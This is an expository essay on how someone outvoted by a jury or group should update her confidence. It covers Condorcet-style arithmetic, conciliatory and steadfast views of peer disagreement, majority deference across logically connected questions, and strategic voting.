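The second factor is 1 because she reached her verdict from $S$ alone, so once $S$ is fixed, the verdict is equally probable whether the defendant is guilty or innocent. The verdict therefore adds nothing for someone who can weigh $S$ correctly. The other jurors can't see $S$, so they have to use $R$, which multiplies the odds of innocence by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5.

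So once she has counted her own vote as evidence, she should not become more confident of innocence because she remembers how evasive the chief witness seemed. If reasoning of that kind is what makes her right 60% of the time, the factor of 1.5 already includes it.

Thomas Kelly once used a similar point to argue that other people's opinions don't matter either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) summarises his argument: people form beliefs from evidence, so anyone who already has the evidence and also counts those beliefs is counting the evidence twice. Critics reply that a forensic expert's reading of a bloodstain is new evidence for anyone unsure whether they read the stain correctly.

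The outvoted member can't use her own verdict to check her reasoning. If she works out that her share of a restaurant bill is $43, learning that a friend also got $43 should make her surer, but reflecting that she got $43 herself should not. Christensen (2011) concludes more generally, in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, that other people's reactions to the evidence can check a person's reasoning, while her own reaction cannot.

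### An unusually strong signal

A competence of 60% is an average, and she may do much better on some questions than on others. If her signal in this case is right 95% of the time, perhaps because she alone recognised the dialect of a voice on a recording, she should multiply the odds on her answer by 19. This replaces the usual 1.5, so she isn't counting her own evidence twice. The table shows how confident she should be in her answer after losing the vote by various margins on a jury of twelve, if the prior is even and the other eleven jurors are each right 60% of the time.

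| Vote against her | Net votes against her among the other eleven | Usual 60% signal | 60% signal, wrongly counted twice | 95% signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 to 5 | 3 | 31% | 40% | 85% |
| 8 to 4 | 5 | 16% | 23% | 71% |
| 9 to 3 | 7 | 8% | 12% | 53% |
| 10 to 2 | 9 | 4% | 6% | 33% |
| 11 to 1 | 11 | 2% | 3% | 18% |

Outweighing a signal that is 95% reliable generally takes eight net votes from judges who are each right 60% of the time. Seven net votes multiply the odds against her by about 17, which is less than the 19 to 1 odds her signal gives in her favor, and eight multiply them by about 26.

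She can rely on her stronger reasoning only if that strength is hers alone. If everyone had found the case that easy, each of the others' votes would also carry odds of 19 to 1, and a net two of those votes against her would leave her only 5% sure of her answer. She must also accept that her other judgments are weaker than she thought. If she is right 60% of the time overall and 95% of the time on one question in ten, she is right only about 56% of the time on the rest.

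Knowing when she has such a signal is harder, because mistakes can also feel compelling. Christensen imagines taking part in trials of a drug that ruins people's algebra without their noticing. He watches recordings of himself on the drug, heatedly defending obvious mistakes. When he next takes a pill that may be the drug or a placebo, he shouldn't be reassured that his reasoning seems clear, because it would seem just as clear on the drug.

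The outvoted member's feeling of certainty is evidence that she is right only if she has it more often when she is right than when she is wrong. To raise the probability that she is right from 60% to 95%, the feeling would have to be nearly thirteen times as common when she is right as when she is wrong. She can test this on past questions whose answers she has since learned. If she had felt this certain about ten of them and was right every time, the odds that such judgments are 95% reliable rather than 60% reliable would rise by a factor of about 100.

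She can also look for advantages she can identify without relying on her reasoning about the case, such as having sat closer to the witness or knowing the defendant's trade, and she should check whether the others have similar ones. The Encyclopedia describes Peter van Inwagen's suggestion that someone may hold firm because she has an insight she can't communicate. Richard Feldman replied that the person on the other side may have one too.

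### Conciliatory views

Christensen calls philosophers "conciliatory" if they think disagreement should often change people's minds a great deal, and "steadfast" if they think people may usually keep their confidence. Most of the debate concerns two people who regard each other as epistemic peers, meaning roughly that each thinks the other is equally likely to be right.

Elga's *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007) defends the equal weight view. On this view, a member who learns that someone disagrees with her should set aside her reasoning on the disputed question and consider how likely she would have thought she was to be right if such a disagreement arose. That probability should be her credence that she is right. If the other person is a peer, it is 50%. The jury model gives the same result because opposing votes from equally reliable members cancel.

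Elga's main argument concerns two friends who judge a long series of horse races and never learn the official results. Suppose that whenever they disagreed, one of them could reasonably be 70% confident that she was right. After fifty disagreements, she would think she had probably been right in about 35 and conclude that she was the better judge. But she has only compared her answers with her friend's, which gives her no evidence that she is the better judge.

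Under the equal weight view, she can still consider the circumstances of a disagreement. If she knows that her friend thinks badly in hot weather and the day is hot, she may favour her own answer. If she calculates that each person owes $28 for a modest restaurant meal and her friend calculates $280, she can reasonably trust her own figure, because before doing the sum she would have expected to be right in any dispute where the other answer looked absurd.

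One objection is that the view would force people to suspend judgment on almost every controversial question, since some of their intelligent, well-informed friends will disagree. Elga replies that few of those friends are peers on the question. In his example, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion, but also about whether people have souls and how much rights matter. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these questions, so she doesn't expect Beth to be as reliable as she is about abortion.

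This reply protects a voter more than a juror. Political opinions come in clusters, so a voter can often say that the majority is wrong about many neighbouring questions, while two jurors who differ over a shop receipt may agree about nearly everything else. The reply also lets the voter rate the majority by her own answers to questions that are just as disputed. Elga answers that once Ann sets aside the whole cluster, there is no fact about what she thinks of Beth's judgment. Christensen doubts this, because Ann still knows that Beth is honest, intelligent and familiar with the arguments. He suggests that the pressure on Ann to change her mind weakens gradually as the disagreement widens, because she has fewer independent grounds for rating Beth.

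### Rating the others independently

Conciliatory views rest on a principle that Christensen calls Independence. When someone assesses how much weight another person's opinion deserves, she should not rely on the reasoning that led to her own opinion on the disputed question. Without a rule like this, a juror could argue that the defendant is innocent, that the seven jurors who voted "guilty" are therefore wrong, and that their votes give her no reason for doubt. An amateur could dismiss any number of experts in the same way.

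Independence seems to fail when someone has good reason to be almost certain. Christensen imagines working out a restaurant bill on paper, checking it with a calculator in several ways, and getting $43 each time. His friend, who appears to be just as careful, announces $45. Most people think he should stay confident of $43, and critics of Independence say that only his own arithmetic could justify that confidence.

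Christensen replies that he can favor his own answer without relying on the arithmetic. Two careful people who have repeatedly checked a simple sum almost never get different answers, so when they do, something strange has happened to one of them. He knows that he isn't joking and was paying attention, but he can't be as sure that the same is true of his friend. He could have reasoned this way before he saw the bill.

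Suppose that one in a thousand people who seem to be checking carefully is joking or distracted, and that he can rule out nine tenths of those possibilities for himself, which leaves a chance of one in 10,000 that he is. If one friend disagrees with him, the odds are 10 to 1 that he is right. If two friends independently announce $45, he is right only if both are joking or distracted, and the chance of that is one in a million. The odds are then 100 to 1 that he is wrong, unless his friends planned the joke together.

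Independence also leaves unclear how much reasoning she must set aside. Her opinion may rest indirectly on much of what she believes, and if she set all of that aside, she would have nothing left with which to judge anyone.

### Steadfast views

In *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2005), Kelly held a strongly steadfast view and denied that widespread disagreement with his thesis gave him good reason to doubt it. According to the Encyclopedia, he argued that the opinions of two disagreeing peers cancel out, so they should believe what the original evidence supports. On this view, a person who had read that evidence correctly could keep her opinion even if every peer and expert rejected it.

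Kelly has since given up this position. In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* (2011), he imagines a mathematician who proves a famous conjecture. The proof is sound and she understands it, but one colleague after another independently examines it and declares it faulty. Kelly says she should become less confident, even though she was right. Suppose that proofs she feels this sure of are sound 99% of the time and that each colleague judges proofs correctly 80% of the time. She should then be 61% sure that her proof is sound after three rejections and 28% sure after four.

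Kelly now defends the total evidence view, on which both the original evidence and other people's opinions of it matter. Suppose two peers have evidence that supports a 20% credence in some hypothesis. One arrives at 20%, and the other misreads the evidence and arrives at 80%. Splitting the difference would put both at 50%, but Kelly finds it implausible that they should have to move equally far, and thinks both should end up below 50%. In another example, the evidence supports 30%, but both peers misread it, arriving at 70% and 90%. If they then settle on 80%, Kelly denies that their compromise makes that figure reasonable. So for Kelly, the opinions of people who misjudged the evidence on this occasion may deserve less weight than their general competence suggests.

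Christensen replies that a conciliatory view concerns only how to respond to the disagreement. The peer who misread the evidence has a separate reason to correct the misreading, and he remains at fault until he does. The peer who read it correctly has encountered misleading evidence, and she isn't unreasonable to take it seriously.

A more practical problem with Kelly's view is that the outvoted member can't tell from the inside whether she is the one who read the evidence correctly. Kelly accepts that bad reasoning can feel exactly like good reasoning, but denies that the two therefore justify a belief equally well. That may be a fair way to judge two jurors whose reasoning we can inspect, but neither juror can use it to decide whether to hold firm. If twelve jurors who are each right 60% of the time all resolve to hold firm whenever their reasoning is sound, all twelve will hold firm. A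 juror who always holds firm will be right 60% of the time, while one who always sides with the majority of the other eleven will be right 75% of the time.

Christensen adds an argument from arithmetic. A $71.20 bill plus a 20% tip, split between two people and rounded up to the next dollar, certainly comes to $43 each. If the outvoted member could give that reasoning its full weight, no number of dissenting friends should make her less confident. Anyone who thinks they should, as Kelly does, must therefore let her set some of her reasoning aside. The same is true when she doubts herself because she is drunk or tired. Justin's *More Hope for Conciliationism*, a recent defence of the conciliatory view, builds on a similar distinction between problems peculiar to disagreement and problems raised by any evidence that one has reasoned badly.

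### When many judges disagree

The two sides differ much less about a large majority than about a single peer. Elga holds that when 99 peers disagree with a person, her own careful thought should count for only a hundredth of the total, as long as those peers judged independently. He admits that this seems odd, but advises people to "follow the Condorcet reasoning where it leads". Kelly thinks that the opinions of independent peers eventually swamp the original evidence as their number grows, and his view then gives nearly the same advice as the equal weight view. His only remaining defense of dissenters is that real opinions are seldom independent.

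The Encyclopedia argues that most of the reasons for holding firm against one peer, such as trust in one's own faculties or a private insight, are too weak to justify a minority opinion. Only views like Kelly's earlier one avoid this conclusion, and most philosophers reject them because they would let a person ignore everyone.

### Mulligan's Bayesian alternative

Mulligan, in *The Epistemology of Disagreement*, thinks both sides go wrong by defending a general rule with a few favourable examples and then forcing it on other cases. He would have the outvoted member estimate the likelihood ratio of the other members' opinions and apply Bayes' rule. The method works for any number of judges, and it allows for differences in competence and for opinions that depend on one another.

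Philosophers often interpret the equal weight view as averaging credences, which conflicts with Bayes' rule. Suppose twelve independent jurors, each 60% reliable, begin with an even prior and split 7 to 5 for guilt. Seven have a credence of 60% in guilt and five have 40%, so the average is 51.7%, while Bayes' rule gives 69%. If 120 such jurors split 70 to 50, the average is still 51.7%, but Bayes' rule gives 99.97%. Averaging would dissolve Goodin's paradox, but only because it leaves out how independent judgments strengthen one another as evidence. Christensen rejects simple averaging for the same reason, since someone who is 92% sure and learns that a peer is 91% sure should become surer.

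For practical use, Mulligan recommends a formula from Christian Genest and Mark Schervish:

$$c_1'=c_1+\sum_{i\ge 2}\lambda_i\,(c_i-\mu_i).$$

Here $c_1$ is the outvoted member's credence before she hears from the others, and $c_1'$ is her credence afterwards. Judge $i$ reports the credence $c_i$, and $\mu_i$ is her expected value for $c_i$ before she hears it. The weight $\lambda_i$ reflects how much independent insight judge $i$ adds.

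In Mulligan's example, three equally successful gamblers each give a horse an 80% chance of winning. The second uses the same method as the first, and the third uses his own statistical system. The first expected the second to report 80%, so his report, which she gives a weight of 0.01, doesn't change her credence. She expected the third to report only 40% and gives his report a weight of 0.3, so her credence rises from 80% to 92%.

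By this formula, an opinion that she fully expected should not change her credence. This does not justify ignoring the result if she always knew she would lose, since her credence before the vote should already have reflected it.

Mulligan gets the equal weight view's verdict by giving a weight of 0.5 to a friend who disagrees about the restaurant bill, and a steadfast verdict by giving a weight near zero to a colleague who denies that 2 + 2 = 4. But he gives the colleague almost no weight because the sum is so obvious, and Christensen and his critics dispute whether the outvoted member may use her own view of a question to decide how much weight another person's opinion deserves. She has to specify that weight to apply Bayes' rule, but she still has to justify it.

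### Agreement theorems

Game theorists have studied the related question of whether two rational people can both know that they disagree. In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), Robert Aumann proved that two people's posteriors for a claim must be equal if they start with the same prior, update by Bayes' rule, and have common knowledge of those posteriors. This holds even if they have learned different things. Common knowledge means that each person knows both posteriors, each knows that the other knows them, and so on.

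In *We Can't Disagree Forever* (1982), John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed that two people with a common prior and finitely many possible pieces of information will agree after finitely many steps if they take turns announcing their credences and updating on what they hear.

Suppose one juror has a 95% signal for innocence, another has a 60% signal for guilt, and the prior is even. The first announces a 95% credence in innocence. The second infers the strength of her signal, combines it with his own, and announces 93%. She then infers his signal and moves to 93% too. If they had only cast ballots, they would have seen one vote on each side but not the strength of either signal.

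Dissent based on an unusually strong signal should therefore be temporary if everyone shares a prior. The juror with the 95% signal who lost 9 to 3 should be 53% sure of her answer. If she could convince the others that her signal was that strong, they should be 53% sure of her answer too.

People can agree without having pooled all they know. Suppose two people each toss a fair coin and see only their own result, and each must say how likely it is that the coins match. Both say 50%, so they agree at once. Neither learns anything from the other's answer, even though together they have enough information to tell whether the coins match.

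People with different priors can continue to disagree openly without anyone making a mistake. Suppose two jurors begin with credences of 20% and 50% in guilt, on a jury whose members are each right 60% of the time. After a 7 to 5 vote for guilt, the first should be 36% sure and the second 69%. The first juror's lower prior does not justify ignoring the vote, and a margin of 20 would bring both above 99.8%.

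Philosophers disagree about whether such differences are reasonable. According to the uniqueness thesis, any body of evidence supports exactly one credence, which for a Bayesian means that only one prior is reasonable. Kelly rejects this and thinks most Bayesians would too. Robin Hanson argued in 2006 that people who agree enough about where their priors came from must have the same priors. A juror might think that she would have had the other juror's prior if she had grown up in his family, and that neither upbringing made people better judges of guilt. She would then find it hard to explain why she trusts her own prior more.

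### How people weigh their own information

In laboratory experiments, people tend to rely too much on their own information. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, pooled data from 13 cascade experiments, in which players with private signals took turns guessing which of two states was true and earned money for being right. He used the data to estimate how often a player's signal was wrong in each situation, so his benchmark for when to follow others allowed for their mistakes.

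Players went against their own signal less than half the time when the evidence favoured doing so. On average they abandoned it only when the odds that it was wrong were above 2 to 1, though anything above even odds would have justified it. This is equivalent to doubling the factor by which a person's own signal multiplies the odds, so a 60% juror would treat herself as a 75% juror. She would keep her answer after losing 6 to 5, when the odds against it are 1.5 to 1, but give it up after losing 7 to 5, when they are 2.25 to 1. A bias of that size could explain some stubborn jurors, but not a voter who stays confident after losing by thousands of independent votes.

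Later experiments suggest that distrust of other people's abilities is only part of the reason. In *Learning in the Household* (2021), John Conlon and colleagues asked married couples in Chennai to guess what was in an urn after drawing balls from it. Husbands' guesses responded less than half as much to their wives' draws as to their own, even when the experimenters told them exactly what their wives had drawn. Wives gave both sets of draws equal weight, but men and women paired with strangers both discounted their partner's draws. In a follow-up, *Not Learning from Others* (2022), people underweighted a partner's draws even when they had watched the partner make them. A ball is equally good evidence whoever draws it, so these subjects had no reason to give their own draws extra weight.

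The timing of a conflict may matter too. In *Non-Bayesian Updating in a Social Learning Experiment* (2022), Roberta De Filippis and colleagues had subjects predict the value of a good after seeing another person's prediction, and again after receiving a signal of their own. Subjects gave their signal about the right weight when it confirmed their first prediction, but too much weight when it contradicted that prediction.

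## Deferring on logically connected questions

So far the outvoted member has faced one question at a time, but her answer usually depends on some of her other beliefs and supports others. Pettit (2006) argues in *When to Defer to Majority Testimony* that these connections can justify her holding out against a majority, even if she grants that its members are as intelligent, informed and impartial as she is and judged independently. If he is right, she can resist Goodin's argument without doubting the voters or giving her own reasoning extra weight.

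Pettit begins with a witness who remembers a car going through a red light. Most of the other bystanders, who were equally well placed to see it, say the light was green. He thinks she should conclude that her eyes deceived her, and he cites Condorcet's theorem in support. But he thinks it would be servile for someone to give up her belief that intelligent design explains the living world better than evolution does, or that abortion is wrong in the way murder is, just because she learns that most people she respects disagree.

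He attributes the difference to how many other beliefs would have to change. The witness can give up her memory of the light and keep nearly all her other beliefs. Someone who gives up her belief about abortion may also have to rethink what makes killing wrong and whether a foetus has the moral standing of a person.

### Three ways of giving way

Pettit assumes that the outvoted member must answer yes or no and can't suspend judgment or settle on a degree of belief. He considers three strategies she might follow and finds a problem with each.

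In local revision, she changes only the belief that the majority has challenged. The new belief then conflicts with related beliefs she has kept. For example, she might now think that abortion is not gravely wrong while still holding all the beliefs that led her to think it was.

In global revision, she adopts the majority's answer to every question on which it disagrees with her. But a majority can hold inconsistent views even when each member is consistent. Suppose three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract, which requires both that the contract was valid and that he broke it.

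| | The contract was valid | The defendant broke it | He is liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | yes | yes | yes |
| Second judge | yes | no | no |
| Third judge | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge on this court holds consistent views, but anyone who adopts all three majority views contradicts herself. Pettit calls this the discursive dilemma, which generalises a result by the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager.

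In local-to-global revision, she defers on one question and then adjusts her other beliefs to fit. Suppose she thought the contract was invalid and the defendant did not break it. If someone first challenges her about validity, she will end up believing that the contract was valid but unbroken, whereas if the first challenge is about the breach, she will end up believing that he broke its terms but that it was invalid. Her final beliefs depend on which question comes up first.

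### Deferring only to large majorities

Pettit finds a supermajority rule safer. Suppose a person defers only when at least 70% of the others disagree with her. If 70% think the contract was valid and 70% think the defendant broke it, at least 40% must think both, so at most 60% can deny that he is liable. That is too few to make her defer on liability, so she can believe that he is liable. With a 60% threshold, she could still end up with inconsistent beliefs. If 60% accept each premise, as few as 20% may accept both, and the other 80% may deny liability, in which case she would have to defer to them.

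List (2006), in *When to defer to supermajority testimony*, works out how high the threshold must be. Take $k$ claims that cannot all be true, although any $k-1$ of them can. A consistent judge accepts at most $k-1$ of these claims, so $n$ judges cast at most $(k-1)n$ votes of acceptance between them. If every claim had the support of more than a fraction

$$\frac{k-1}{k}$$

of the judges, there would be more votes than that. A threshold above this fraction therefore rules out the inconsistency, and nothing lower does, because the judges might divide into $k$ equal groups that each reject a different claim.

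The contract case has three claims (valid, broken, not liable), so the threshold must be above two thirds. If liability depended on three premises instead of two, there would be four claims, and four judges could give each of them 75% support. Ten connected claims need a threshold above 90%, and a hundred need one above 99%. The beliefs Pettit wants to protect belong to large networks, so only near-unanimity would be safe. List suggests that someone who defers might settle for less than full consistency, since a threshold above $(k-1)/k$ at least excludes contradictions among $k$ or fewer claims.

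In the standard jury model, supermajority deference also makes poor use of the evidence. If competence is 0.6, a large electorate will give the true answer about 60% of its votes, so a member with a 70% threshold will hardly ever defer to it. She would ignore a vote of 6,000 to 4,000 but change her mind after a vote of 7 to 3, although the first is much stronger evidence, with a margin of 2,000 rather than 4.

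### One set of probabilities

Pettit's argument concerns yes-or-no beliefs. List considers the reply that she should instead update her credences by Bayes' rule. He answers that this would not tell her what to believe outright, and that it requires precise assumptions about how reliable and independent the judges are. But Goodin's argument is about credences, and the standard jury model supplies those assumptions.

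Suppose the outvoted member sits on a court of seven and thinks the contract was invalid and the defendant did not break it. Two of her colleagues think the contract was valid and he broke it, so he is liable. Two think it was valid but he did not break it, and two think it was invalid but he broke its terms. With her vote included, the court holds by 4 to 3 that the contract was valid, by 4 to 3 that he broke it, and by 5 to 2 that he is not liable.

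Each judge has a competence of 0.6 on each premise and judges the two premises independently. Before anyone judged the case, each premise had a 50% chance of being true, independently of the other, so the four combinations of true and false premises were equally likely. Her six colleagues accept each premise by 4 to 2, which multiplies the odds that it is true by (0.6/0.4)², or 2.25.

| Possibility | Credence after her own judgment | Factor from her colleagues' votes | Final credence |
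|---|---|---|---|
| valid and broken | 16% | 5.06 | 36% |
| valid, not broken | 24% | 2.25 | 24% |
| not valid, broken | 24% | 2.25 | 24% |
| neither | 36% | 1 | 16% |

She should now be 60% sure that the contract was valid, 60% sure that the defendant broke it, and 36% sure that he is liable. These figures cannot conflict, because each is a sum of entries in the last column. She would reach the same column if she counted the votes on the breach first.

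However, if she now believes whatever she considers more likely than not, she will believe that the contract was valid, that the defendant broke it, and that he is not liable, which she considers 64% likely. Joint updating keeps her credences consistent, but the beliefs she forms by that rule can still be inconsistent. Anyone who is 60% sure of each of two unrelated claims faces the same problem even without deferring to others, so deference is not the cause.

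Joint updating also removes the trouble with local revision, because a change in one credence spreads to the others. Suppose someone is 80% sure that a foetus has the moral standing of a person. If it does, she is 90% sure that abortion is gravely wrong, and if it doesn't, she is 10% sure, so she is 74% sure that abortion is gravely wrong. She then learns of a vote that multiplies the odds against that view by 10. Her credence that abortion is gravely wrong should fall to 22%, and her credence that a foetus has the standing of a person should fall to 46%, although nobody voted on that question.

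Her other beliefs can also protect the challenged one, as Pettit's intuition suggests. If a second independent vote had supported her view of the foetus just as strongly, her confidence that abortion is gravely wrong would rise from 22% to 42%. This protection depends on her remaining confident in the connected beliefs after taking account of other people's votes on them.

### Why separate counts mislead

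Adopting the majority's answer on liability can be a mistake even when the majority is right about both premises. In the next table, the court is larger, but the outvoted member's colleagues still divide equally among the same three views. The last column shows what she would conclude if she applied the margin formula to the liability votes alone, starting from even odds.

| Judges, including her | Vote for and against each premise | Vote for and against liability | Credence in each premise | Credence in liability | Liability, from its own count |
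|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 to 3 | 2 to 5 | 60% | 36% | 23% |
| 10 | 6 to 4 | 3 to 7 | 69% | 48% | 16% |
| 13 | 8 to 5 | 4 to 9 | 77% | 60% | 12% |
| 34 | 22 to 12 | 11 to 23 | 98% | 97% | 0.8% |

On the court of thirteen, the outvoted member agrees with the majority that the defendant is not liable, but the votes should persuade her that he is liable. Eight of the nine judges who reject liability accept one of the two premises, though they disagree about which one. The vote on liability gives her no further evidence, because each judge's vote on it follows from that judge's votes on the premises, which she has already counted.

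The last column also shows that she can't treat the three counts as separate pieces of evidence. If she did, then with ten judges she would be 69% sure of each premise and 84% sure that the defendant is not liable. But if each premise is 69% likely, the chance that both are true is at least 38%, so the chance that he is not liable is at most 62%.

She would face the same difficulty with numerical answers. In *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2026) imagine three experts who estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its total output. Each expert's figures are consistent. The median estimates are 106,000 euros per worker and 26 million workers, which imply a total output of 2,756 billion euros, but the median estimate of total output is 2,900 billion. Dietrich and List prove that no rule can always avoid such conflicts if it settles each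 connected question only from the opinions on that question, treats all judges equally and meets a few other modest conditions.

Lahno blames the discursive dilemma on a related assumption, that the same pattern of votes should lead to the same verdict whatever the claim. He thinks this assumption loses its appeal once we see that sighting a shark and failing to see one carry different weight, and he recommends using Bayes' rule instead of counting votes.

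### Competence on premises and conclusions

The standard jury model cannot hold for every question in a connected set if judges are only moderately competent on each premise. List gives the example of someone who has a 70% chance of recognising the truth of each of two independent claims, and so only a 49% chance of recognising that both are true.

On the contract court, where competence on each premise is 0.6, a judge has a 36% chance of voting "liable" when both premises are true and the defendant is therefore liable. She has a 76% chance of correctly voting "not liable" when exactly one premise is true, and an 84% chance when neither is. Most of a large court would therefore reject liability whether or not the defendant was liable. If he was, the court would almost certainly accept both premises, contradicting its own verdict.

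A judge needs competence above 71% on each of two premises to have a better than even chance of recognising that both are true. With ten premises, she needs more than 93% on each. Dietrich and List show that inconsistent majorities would disappear as a group grew if its members were independent and competent on every question, but they consider those assumptions very unrealistic.

Whether a court should vote on the premises or directly on the conclusion depends partly on its size. Bovens and Rabinowicz, in *Democracy and Argument*, compare the two methods with formulas that we can apply to the contract case. With three judges, a direct vote on liability gives the right verdict 73% of the time, and separate votes on the premises do so 71% of the time. With 101 judges, the figures are 75% and 98%. The direct vote does well on small courts only because it favours "not liable", and a court that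 always gave that verdict would be right 75% of the time.

Bovens and Rabinowicz find that the direct vote does better when the group is small, its members are not very competent and the premises are unlikely to be true. If the aim is to be right for the right reasons, voting on the premises is always better. Hartmann and Sprenger (2011), in *Judgment aggregation and the problem of tracking the truth*, prove a similar result for a large class of procedures.

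The outvoted member should therefore give most attention to votes on questions that people judged directly, and derive the other answers from those. On the contract court, the questions judged directly are the two premises, but in other cases they are hard to identify. Some people may base their view of abortion on their view of the foetus, while others may react to abortion first and find their premises afterwards. Dietrich and List note that the results of a premise-based method depend on which questions count as premises, and that there may be no clear way to choose them for systems such as the economy or the climate. A member who defers on the premises and derives the rest therefore faces much of the arbitrariness that Pettit found in local-to-global revision.

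She can apply Bayes' rule without choosing premises, but she has to know how each person's answers depend on one another. The number of possibilities doubles with each independent yes-or-no claim, so ten claims allow 1,024 and thirty allow more than a billion. Nobody can do the calculation for a whole system of moral or political beliefs.

*Truth-tracking judgment aggregation over interconnected issues* (Bozbay 2015) models a group whose members have private evidence about two connected questions and all want the true answers. In this model, if each question is decided by its own quota of votes, no choice of quotas both encourages members to vote as their evidence suggests and always reaches the decision that the group's combined evidence supports.

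Pettit concludes that on deeply embedded beliefs "you are on your own" and should not change them merely because most of your equals disagree. His argument shows that adopting the majority's answers one by one is a bad policy. But a member who keeps all her credences unchanged is in effect giving the votes a likelihood ratio of 1, which is wrong if she thinks the voters are competent and independent on even one of the connected questions.

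## Voting and arguing against a view one now thinks probable

An outvoted member who accepts the arithmetic and privately concedes that the majority is probably right still has to decide how to vote if there is another ballot, whether to keep arguing for her old answer, and which answer to investigate. Whether she should obey the group's decision is a separate question. Her updated credence is the right one to bet on, but letting it guide how she votes, argues or investigates can make the group less accurate.

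### Copying the expected majority

List and Pettit (2003), in *An Epistemic Free-Riding Problem?*, ask what happens when a group's members understand Condorcet's theorem. In the mildest case, everyone first announces her own judgment honestly. Each member then sees that the majority is more likely to be right than she is, so everyone votes with the majority. The group is as reliable as before, because the announced judgments still decide the answer, but the ballot no longer shows the margin. Suppose twelve jurors, each right 60% of the time, announce 7 to 5 for guilt and then vote 12 to 0. An outsider who takes the ballot for twelve independent votes will put the probability of guilt at 99% instead of 69%.

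Copying does more damage when it replaces a judgment the group has not yet heard. Suppose five judges are each right 60% of the time.

| How the five vote | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| All five vote on their own judgment | 68.3% |
| One copies the first judge | 64.8% |
| Two, three or four copy the first judge | 60% |

Two copiers are enough to reduce the group's accuracy to that of the first judge, because the three of them form a majority. In a group of 101, independent voting gives the right answer 97.9% of the time. If fifty members copy one judge, the figure falls to 60%.

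A member who hears the other four judgments and votes with the majority of all five, including her own, raises her chance of voting correctly from 60% to 68.3%, so copying is tempting. If only she does this, the verdict doesn't change. But unless the other four are tied, her vote adds no evidence to theirs, and anyone who thinks she voted independently will overestimate the margin.

When members vote one after another, a cascade can make the outcome depend on the order of voting. List and Pettit imagine ten jurors, six of whom privately reach the right answer. If the first two voters agree, everyone else follows them, so the jury is unanimously right if two of the six vote first and unanimously wrong if two of the other four do.

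### The structure of the game

List and Pettit point out that this is not quite a prisoners' dilemma, in which each person does better by defecting whatever the others do. A member benefits from copying only while the others judge for themselves. If she knows that they are all copying one judge, their agreement is no better evidence than that judge's report alone, and she gains nothing by joining them.

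A true dilemma can arise when judging takes effort, as it does for a committee with a large pile of job applications. Suppose a right decision is worth 100 points to each of five members, and a member who forms a judgment loses 12 points for the effort. Members who don't judge vote for whichever answer leads among those who do, and a coin flip settles ties. One member can expect the following.

| | The other four judge | None of the other four judges |
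|---|---|---|
| She judges | 68.3 − 12 = 56.3 | 60 − 12 = 48 |
| She doesn't judge | 64.8 | 50 |

She does better by not judging, however many of the others judge, because her judgment raises the group's chance of being right by at most ten percentage points. If everyone reasons this way, each member gets 50 points instead of 56.3. List and Pettit describe the same ranking, in which each member most wants to be the only one who shirks and least wants to be the only one who works. The figures here include cases where her vote decides the result, which List and Pettit set aside.

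If a gain of only 3 points were enough to make judging worthwhile, she would do the work when the other four did, since her judgment then adds about 3.5. Shirking is more attractive in large groups, because when a hundred judges who are each right 60% of the time have done the work, one more adds about a tenth of a percentage point.

List and Pettit suggest that a "happy flaw" in human reasoning may protect groups from copying. People find it hard to keep believing that others are as competent as they are once those others disagree with them, so they stick to their own judgments. Having everyone vote at once and in secret is a more dependable remedy, but it rules out any discussion in which members reveal their judgments, and people may put less thought into votes that nobody sees.

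### Voting as if one's vote decides

Even a member who wants only the group to be right can have reason to vote for an answer she thinks improbable. Zach Barnett (2019), in *Philosophy Without Belief*, describes a five-player logic team that answers yes-or-no problems by majority vote. The star player is right 90% of the time and the others 75% of the time, and their errors are independent. A weaker player works out her answer and then sees that the star has voted the other way. The odds are now 3 to 1 that the star is right. But the team is right 93% of the time if all five vote for the answers they worked out themselves, and only 90% of the time if everyone copies the star.

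The loss depends on how many players copy and on how good the star is.

| Star's reliability | All vote for their own answers | One player copies the star | Two or more copy the star |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 91.8% | 90.0% | 85% |
| 90% | 92.8% | 92.8% | 90% |
| 95% | 93.9% | 95.6% | 95% |

The weaker player's vote matters only if the other four split two against two. If the star is right 85% of the time and each of the other players 75%, her answer is only 35% likely to be right when the star disagrees with her. But if the other four are tied, three 75% players, including her, support her answer and only the star and one other oppose it, so it is 61% likely to be right. She should therefore vote for it. In *Six Roles for Inclination*, Barnett (2024) explains that she is voting for the answer most likely to be right if her vote makes a difference, not the one most likely to be right overall.

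He gives the 90% star as a case in which a player should vote for her own answer. But with those figures, it does no harm if only one player copies the star. When the other four are tied, the two answers are equally likely, so her vote doesn't affect the team's chances. If the star is right 95% of the time, she should copy the star's answer. Barnett accepts that deferring is sometimes best, for example if the star is right 99% of the time and the weaker player 60%. He adds that voting for one's own answer helps only if the players' errors don't usually coincide.

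Under a different voting rule, the same reasoning can lead a member to abandon her judgment. List and Pettit discuss a jury that can convict only unanimously, a case Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer analysed in 1998. One juror's vote matters only if all the others vote "guilty". If each juror is right 60% of the time and the other eleven vote as they judge, a juror with an even prior who privately judged the defendant innocent should be 98% sure of his guilt when all eleven vote "guilty". She may therefore vote "guilty" whatever she thinks of the evidence, and a secret ballot won't stop her, because she doesn't need to know how anyone else voted.

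These arguments concern judgments that the group has not yet counted. Once a jury has announced a 7 to 5 split, an outvoted juror's first judgment has already been counted. If the jurors vote again, she can join the majority without making the verdict less reliable, as long as they keep a record of the first count.

### Inclination instead of belief

Barnett calls the attitude behind the weaker player's vote an inclination. It is her judgment based on the evidence about the question itself, setting aside other people's opinions. Similarly, when a judge tells jurors to disregard a video that the police obtained illegally, a juror can say that the remaining evidence points to innocence and still be sure that the defendant is guilty.

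A player's inclination can differ from her belief about what the evidence supports. A logic problem supports its correct answer, so a player who trusts the star should also believe that the problem supports the star's answer, even though her own working still leads her to the other one. Her inclination can change if the disagreement prompts her to check her working and she finds a mistake, but the star's vote alone doesn't change it.

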